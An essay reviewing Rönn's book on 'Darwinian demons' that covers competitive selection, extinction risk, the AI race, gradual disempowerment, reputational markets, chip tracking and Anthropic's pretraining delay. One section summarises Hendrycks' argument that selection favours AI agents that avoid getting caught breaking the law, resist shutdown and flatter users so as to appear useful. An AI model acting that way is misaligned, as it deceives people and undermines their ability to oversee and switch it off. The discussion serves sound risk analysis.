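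Only the rows with a "yes" or "probably" are multipolar traps, so "Darwinian demon" is the wider term. The difference matters for remedies because influencers might welcome a rule that bound them all. A tax haven would lose from such a rule, so other countries would have to pay it or force it to comply.

The book's opening story has the same ambiguity. Picher, Oklahoma, grew rich on lead and zinc mining, but its heaps of toxic waste eventually made it uninhabitable. Rönn argues that the mine executives were not evil and that the pursuit of profit led them to do harm. That may be so, but the residents and miners bore most of the damage, and Rönn's name for the problem, like "Moloch", makes it easy to forget who profited. He wants less talk of "bad apples" and more attention to the system that produces them, though he still holds people responsible for what they do.

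### Why everything isn't cancer

As a teenager, Rönn wrote simple simulations of evolution in which defectors tended to win. He told The Jim Rutt Show that this puzzled him, because the cells in a human body cooperate instead of all defecting as cancer cells do.

Rönn answers that selection works at more than one level. Inside a body, a cell that divides faster leaves more descendants. But bodies also compete with one another, and a body that cancer kills early leaves fewer offspring. Selection among bodies therefore favours ways of controlling cells, such as limits on division, orderly cell death and an immune system that attacks tumours. Rönn uses the term "Darwinian angel" for a selection pressure that rewards mutually beneficial cooperation. The control over cells is imperfect. As Rutt noted, cancer mostly strikes people after they have had their children, when selection does little to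 prevent it.

Rönn finds the same conflict at every major transition in the history of life. Short strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, copy themselves faster than long ones, so strands of only 218 units could have crowded out the longer strands that life needed. He thinks membranes solved this by giving long strands a protected place to grow. Later, some genes copied themselves around the genome at the organism's expense, and other genes evolved to suppress them. Bacteria evolved defences that cut up the genetic material of viruses. Much later, language let tribes agree on norms and laws. The last row of Rönn's table lists arms races between nations, with a question mark for the solution.

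The question mark is a serious problem for the analogy. Bodies evolved defences against cancer because there were many bodies, and those with poor defences died while others lived. Greenberg pointed out that selection among groups cannot correct a mistake that kills every group. There is only one global civilisation, so it would have to plan its solution before the disaster.

Cooperation isn't always good for a group's members, either. Rönn observes that a religion or state can last longer by punishing people who leave, and that a culture may succeed without benefiting its members.

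### The fragility of life hypothesis

Rönn conjectures that evolution tends to produce adaptations that end life, and that Earth has so far been lucky. This is his most original idea, and it has no counterpart in Alexander or Boeree. He adapts Bostrom's metaphor of an urn, in which each ball drawn is a new technology and a black ball destroys civilisation. In Rönn's version, the balls are mutations and a black ball destroys all life.

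To explain why nobody would notice the danger, Rönn imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. A "kamikaze gene" helps its carriers at first, then makes them use up everything in the room. After 126 generations, only one room still has life. Its inhabitants see an unbroken record of survival and conclude that life is safe.

The arithmetic works if one room in six dies out in each generation, since 10 billion × (5/6)¹²⁶ is about 1.05. But Rönn writes that a sixth of the *population* is born with the gene, which would doom nearly every room at once.

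The story shows that a record of survival is weak evidence of safety, because anyone alive to examine their past will find such a record. It does not show that life is fragile, because the survivors would have the same record if only one room in 600 died out per generation and about 8.1 billion rooms survived. Some philosophers would count our existence as evidence for the safer universe, because it contains far more people.

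Narrow escapes are better evidence, since survivors can find traces of them. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when an adaptation destroys the population that has it. In a mathematical model by the ecologists Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, prey become so good at avoiding predators that they spend too little time eating and breeding, and die out. Starving *Myxococcus xanthus* bacteria form colonies to share resources, but freeloaders can evolve and destroy the colony. Rönn acknowledges that such cases wipe out at most one species.

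He therefore turns to the mass extinctions. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms. Rönn lists five later catastrophes in which algae, plants or bacteria may have changed the climate or the oceans. These explanations are hypotheses, and in two of the cases volcanic activity came first. The cyanobacteria themselves survived, so they were a demon only in the sense that they harmed others.

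The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is weaker evidence still. Rönn thinks life on other planets probably destroyed itself early, but a planet where microbes lived for billions of years without becoming complex would also show no sign of civilisation. He also cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler that the transitions leading to intelligent life were very improbable, which would explain the lack of signs without any self-destruction.

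Rönn's last piece of evidence is the danger humanity is in now. He told The Jim Rutt Show that one estimate puts the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year, which would add up to 63% over a century. He cites a 2022 study estimating that a large war between Russia and the United States would kill 5 billion people. But a great deal of life on Earth would survive even that war.

When a reader asked for the best arguments against the hypothesis, Rönn named the diversity of life. If organisms are varied enough, no single mutant can easily kill them all, and standard equations for competing populations suggest the survivors would settle into a new balance. He thinks the best tests would be detailed simulations and a search for life elsewhere in the solar system.

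This counter-argument is strong for the present day but much weaker for the period when all life may have lived around a few vents on the ocean floor, where one virus or predator might have wiped it out. Human civilisation is in some ways closer to that early stage, because its parts depend on one another and there is no other civilisation to replace it.

### Would anyone choose a safe AI?

Rönn doubts that knowing how to build aligned AI (AI that reliably acts on human values) would be enough, because companies and armies might not choose it. He compares the problem to one with driverless cars. By his account, a 2016 study in *Science* found that most people thought such cars should protect everyone, even at their passengers' expense, but were three times less likely to buy one that did. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a chief executive would likewise prefer an AI that maximised profit, and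 an army would prefer one that won wars.

The car example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each buyer would like everyone else to own the considerate car. A government could solve it by requiring the same rule in every car, but no government can do that for rival armies. The comparison also applies to only part of AI alignment. Customers want an AI that does what they ask, so the market rewards that part, but they have much less reason to pay for an AI that protects strangers.

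Hendrycks (2023) used the same three conditions in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, eighteen months before Rönn's book, and credited them to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Rönn mostly discusses pressures on the companies and states that choose AI systems, whereas Hendrycks applies selection to the systems themselves. He expects companies to run many kinds of AI agent and copy the most successful. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better. Agents that are harder to switch off will last longer. Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish" because they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

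Selection may not make AI systems selfish, because people decide which systems to copy, much as breeders decide which dogs to breed, and dogs are tamer than wolves. But Hendrycks points out that a system can also succeed by only appearing useful, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. The outcome therefore depends on how well people can tell a safe system from one that only looks safe. If they can't, their choices won't favour safety.

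### Losing influence slowly

Rönn said in 2025 that he worried more about people gradually losing influence than about suddenly losing control of a superintelligence, because AI progress seemed to need exponentially more computing power, which pointed to slower change. He added that he might change his mind. Even the worst dictators have had to keep their people alive and working, but a government that could turn money directly into AI labour would not need to. Rönn compared people in such a future to rats in a city, who live on what trickles down to them and have no control over it.

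*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), published four months after Rönn's book, works out this danger in detail. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

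Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Each loss of influence also makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that profit from automation can use their profits to shape laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues, like Critch, think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because competition would still push companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI. Human systems have done terrible things even while they depended on people, and AI could remove that dependence.

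Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people who fight back. He expects major conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise, and answered that companies enriched by AI would use their power against such efforts. That is a reason to expect resistance to be hard, but it doesn't prove that resistance would fail. Rönn gives an example of governments changing incentives, in which European Union rules on fishing and pollution have given the Baltic Sea a chance to recover. But timing matters a great deal, because a strike works only while employers need workers. People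 who wait until AI has replaced them will have much less to bargain with.

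## What Rönn proposes: reputation, supply chains and control of chips

Rönn wants to change incentives until cooperation is the strategy that survives. He starts from *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), where Martin Nowak sets out five ways cooperators can do better than defectors:

- **Kin selection:** relatives help one another because they share genes, as when a bee dies for its hive.
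- **Direct reciprocity:** two parties who keep meeting return each other's favours.
- **Network reciprocity:** cooperators deal mostly with other cooperators nearby.
- **Indirect reciprocity:** people treat you according to how you treated others.
- **Multi-level selection:** groups of cooperators outcompete groups of defectors.

### How much a reputation has to reveal

Nowak gives a condition for each mechanism. Indirect reciprocity can last if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing another person's reputation, *c* is what the helper gives up, and *b* is what the recipient gains.

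The condition follows from the donation game, which *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* describes. Suppose helping takes 2 points from the giver and gives the receiver 5. Two cooperators who help each other gain 3 points each. A defector gives nothing, gets 5 from cooperators who don't know its record and gets 0 from those who do, for an average of 5 × (1 − *q*). That is less than 3 whenever *q* is above 2/5.

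This shows when cooperation can last once nearly everyone cooperates. Reaching that point is harder, because cooperators waste help on defectors they don't recognise. With the same payoffs and *q* = 0.5, cooperators do better than defectors only if they make up more than two thirds of the population. At *q* = 0.8, the threshold falls to one sixth. A reputation system therefore needs a critical mass of users, which gets smaller as its information improves.

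The rule for assigning bad reputations also matters. The simplest rule gives a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help, even if the person they refused is a defector. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later studies showed that this rule can't keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that evolution in their model favoured a stricter norm, under which people earn a bad reputation by helping someone who has one and a good reputation by refusing. Rönn's proposal has a similar rule, since a company would lower its own score by trading with a low scorer.

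### Why Rönn keeps two of the five

In the last part of his online summary, Rönn sets aside three of Nowak's mechanisms because they work at too small a scale to solve the world's problems. Kin selection works within families, direct reciprocity between pairs, and network reciprocity in small groups. That leaves multi-level selection, which he interprets as a dominant power that punishes defectors, and indirect reciprocity, which he would build into the world economy.

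Rönn dismisses direct reciprocity too quickly. The AI race has a few leading companies and two leading states, which deal with one another constantly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that watch each other can sometimes sustain restraint without a third party. Rönn's own example of rivals stepping back from disaster is also a direct exchange. He told Clearer Thinking that China and the United States might cooperate on AI only when war was close, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Americans agreed to remove missiles from Turkey and the Soviets agreed to keep theirs out of Cuba.

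His use of multi-level selection is loose as well, since a world government would have no rival groups to outcompete.

### The case for and against central power

Central power works inside a country, but no central power governs rival states. As Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show, the United Nations has no means of enforcement, and countries that had promised to arrest Vladimir Putin for the International Criminal Court have let him visit and leave.

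Rönn's hopeful example is the European Union. About 14% of the world's countries have given up some sovereignty to it without being conquered. They joined for access to a large single market, which was more valuable than anything the UN has been able to offer.

The example shows that a voluntary union needs a benefit it can withhold from outsiders. It is less encouraging for AI, because a country that stays out of the single market loses trade, while one that stays out of an agreement to slow AI might win the race. Members of such an agreement would need to control something that the holdout could not do without.

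Rönn's main fear about central power is permanent tyranny. He cites Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the source of the urn metaphor. Bostrom argues that some future invention could make the destruction of civilisation very likely unless the world had much stronger policing and global government. To show what that might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officers monitor for anyone who might be building a weapon. He uses the example to ask how much freedom people should give up for safety, and does not recommend the system.

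Rönn adds that a world government with the single goal of preventing catastrophe would sacrifice everything else people value, just as a company sacrifices everything to profit. Jim Rutt joked that he would support a world government once there were five worlds, so that people could compare them and move. Alexander's superintelligent gardener would pose the same danger in an extreme form. Rönn still wants more central authority over nuclear weapons and pollution, as long as people can vote on what that authority does.

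### Suppliers that can say no

Rönn would use the fact that nobody makes anything complicated alone, rather than rely on a world police force. He describes a man who spent six months and $1,500 making a chicken sandwich from scratch, including growing the ingredients. An advanced AI system depends on far more people than a sandwich does. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits.

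Rönn calls a supplier like this a "governance node". Others cannot do without it, so it can stop a dangerous project by refusing to supply it. Uranium suppliers could play the same role for nuclear weapons, and laboratory equipment makers could play it for engineered viruses.

This remedy is less decentralised than he suggests. The AI supply chain is governable because a handful of companies dominate it, and the remedy would give those companies a great deal of power over everyone else. If they agreed to boycott a customer, they might break competition law.

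### A reputational market, step by step

The suppliers would need to know whom to refuse, so Rönn proposes a "reputational market", which he agreed might be the most novel part of the book. It is a kind of prediction market, where people bet on future events and the prices show how likely the bettors think those events are. Rönn took the idea from the economist Robin Hanson's "futarchy", a form of government in which people vote on goals and bet on how to reach them.

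The process begins with a survey of what participants value for its own sake. Participants then propose ways to measure those values, such as life expectancy for health. In a survey of more than 2,100 people that Rönn cites, 37% called personal agency very important, but only 19% said so of reducing global suffering, which ranked 15th. If a market reflected those answers, a company might face a lighter penalty for harming people far away.

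Traders next bet on what a particular company will do, for example whether its next AI model will help terrorists carry out a major attack by a certain date. Rutt, who has followed prediction markets since the early 2000s, asked how anyone would settle such a bet. Someone would have to define a major attack and show that this company's model, not a rival's, made a real difference. Rönn replied that police might find the attacker's conversation with the model on the attacker's computer, but he conceded that attribution is hard and hoped that good practice would develop.

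Nobody can collect on a bet that civilisation will end, so traders have no financial reason to price that risk correctly. This has no easy fix, because any smaller event they bet on instead would be an imperfect sign of the larger one. Traders can also lose money by giving a successful warning. If suppliers cut off the company because traders expect an attack, the attack may never happen, and those who bet on it lose. One possible fix, drawn from Hanson's scheme, is to make each bet conditional on the company keeping its suppliers and refund everyone if it loses them.

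Many bets would also depend on information that only the company has. Rönn would let traders vote on which documents would most change their predictions. Publishing them would temporarily raise the company's score, and refusing would lower it as the settlement date approached. Rutt suggested a second bet on whether the company would disclose enough, with the first bet refunded if it did not. A company with something terrible to hide would still prefer the penalty unless it grew as large as the damage from disclosure.

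Next, the market combines the predictions into a score. In Rönn's example, traders expect an imaginary company, BigOil Inc., to emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon and cause the loss of 1,053 years of healthy life. Each million tonnes has a weight of 0.05 and each thousand years lost has a weight of 0.1, so the score is 0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.1203. A higher score is worse because both items are harms.

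The weights decide a great deal. Compare BigOil with a second imaginary company that emits more carbon but harms fewer people directly:

| | Carbon (million tonnes) | Healthy life lost (thousand years) | Score with Rönn's weights | Score with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BigOil Inc.** | 0.3 | 1.053 | 0.120 | 0.083 |
| **Second company** | 2 | 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.205 |

BigOil is slightly worse under Rönn's weights, but swapping the weights makes the second company much worse. Rönn hoped that competing markets would converge on similar scores, as bookmakers converge on similar odds. Rutt pointed out that bookmakers converge because anyone can profit from a difference in their odds by betting on both sides. If two markets produce the same predictions but use different weights for carbon and health, no one can profit by trading on the difference in their scores. Rönn accepted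 this and said that people would have to trust the wisdom of the crowd to some extent.

Rönn has good reason to want something better than ESG ratings, which score companies' environmental and social conduct. By his account, scores from different agencies have an average correlation of only 54%, compared with 94% to 96% for credit ratings. One agency gives greenhouse gases 24 times the weight that another does. ESG ratings also reward promises, whereas his market would reward correct predictions of results. That is an improvement, but credit agencies agree because they all predict the same thing, whether a borrower will repay. Rönn's market would still have disagreements about values.

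### Who has to care first

The last step is to attach consequences to a low score. Rönn imagines a company called Irresponsible AI Inc. whose score collapses because traders think its model may help terrorists. If TSMC keeps making chips for the company, TSMC's score falls too. ASML then has to choose between dropping TSMC as a customer and losing points itself, so it pressures TSMC, which cuts off the AI company.

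But each company in the chain cares about its score only if the next one does. Rönn compares this to nesting dolls and admits that somebody at the centre must care for other reasons. His candidates are pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in OECD countries. Their members will retire decades from now and need the world to still be livable then. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy also loses money when one of its companies damages the others.

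However, Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show that chief executives do harm because boards press them for profit, investors press the boards, and those investors face pressure from their own investors. Pension funds are near the top of that chain, so asking them to start the process means asking the investors who create the pressure to reduce it, although some have pushed companies to cut emissions. Pension funds also have limited power over a company like ASML, which can pay for research out of its sales.

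The critical-mass calculation makes the same problem look harder. A supplier that refuses a big customer while others keep selling loses money and changes little, just as a few cooperators among defectors do badly. Once most suppliers use the scores, ignoring them becomes risky. Rönn does not explain how the system would grow from a few suppliers using the scores to most of them. He writes that reputational markets are no "silver bullet" and that the world also needs central rules.

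So far, governments have done the most to turn AI suppliers into governance nodes. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Rönn thinks such conflicts could eventually lead to a shared international project, because China controls many of the minerals that chipmakers need and each side can hurt the other. But repeated refusals to sell give customers more reason to replace a supplier, and Rönn also told Clearer Thinking that China is racing to build its own chip industry.

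### Lucid Computing and the location of chips

Rönn has since worked on the much narrower problem of checking where AI chips are. He co-founded Lucid Computing, which develops technology to do this. In 2025 he told Clearer Thinking that chips might one day block the training of an AI unless its developers could prove it safe. A small program in a protected part of the chip would check the training method. He admitted that this was not yet realistic, partly because nobody can predict exactly what a large neural network will do, so his company had started with checking location.

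A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. The chip must also prove its identity with a secret key, or a smuggler could have a different machine reply for it.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. A chip designer can refuse to sell to a customer and still lose track of its chips through middlemen.

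The technology is closer to use than the industry has suggested in public. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built optional software to verify its chips' location but had not yet released it. In March 2026, the American chip industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him that the company could track its chips.

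Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted. In late 2026, Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. The requirement may turn out to be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a layperson's reading of the version that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) notes that the Commerce Department would choose among several options, of which location signals are only one. Another is periodic inspection, which a smuggler could prepare for if it were scheduled. The department would have up to a year to impose any requirement.

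Lucid's work now extends beyond verifying where chips are. The *Lucid Computing* page of MATS, a research training programme where Rönn is a mentor, lists projects on proving which AI model ran on which hardware without revealing the model itself. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a programme in which a government-funded institute will attack the company's technology. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. The goals, which have not yet been demonstrated, include detecting a chip that someone has moved and estimating computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%.

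Location checks help a government enforce a ban it has already decided on. They don't show what a chip is training, and a company in a banned country can rent chips abroad. The fishers of Alanya could see an intruder's boat, but AI companies have no way yet to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to slow down. A solution to that harder problem, from Lucid or others, would matter more to Rönn's plan than location checks because it would raise *q*.

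### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

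He also described a "Race to the Top" much like the safety competition Boeree had asked AI leaders for. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. This is indirect reciprocity without a formal score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that recruits may praise a practice just to get hired. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race on safety.

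Rönn had said that a company that paused would lose investors and staff. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause, and this one may have been too small to worry them.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would postpone dangerous AI by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the effect and got a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay and still makes much of the progress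 it would have made.

The same essay announced an experiment that could matter more, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that following this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that sets an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

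It is unclear whether other companies can tell if the delay is real. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is a LessWrong post that quotes the announcement. One reader of the post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could offer better evidence, and Anthropic has begun to let them in. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) argued that monitors change behaviour only when a government can punish what they find, as it can with banks.

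The delay shows that a leading company can exercise a little restraint without waiting for its rivals, but not that it can leave the race. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Earlier in the year, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary.
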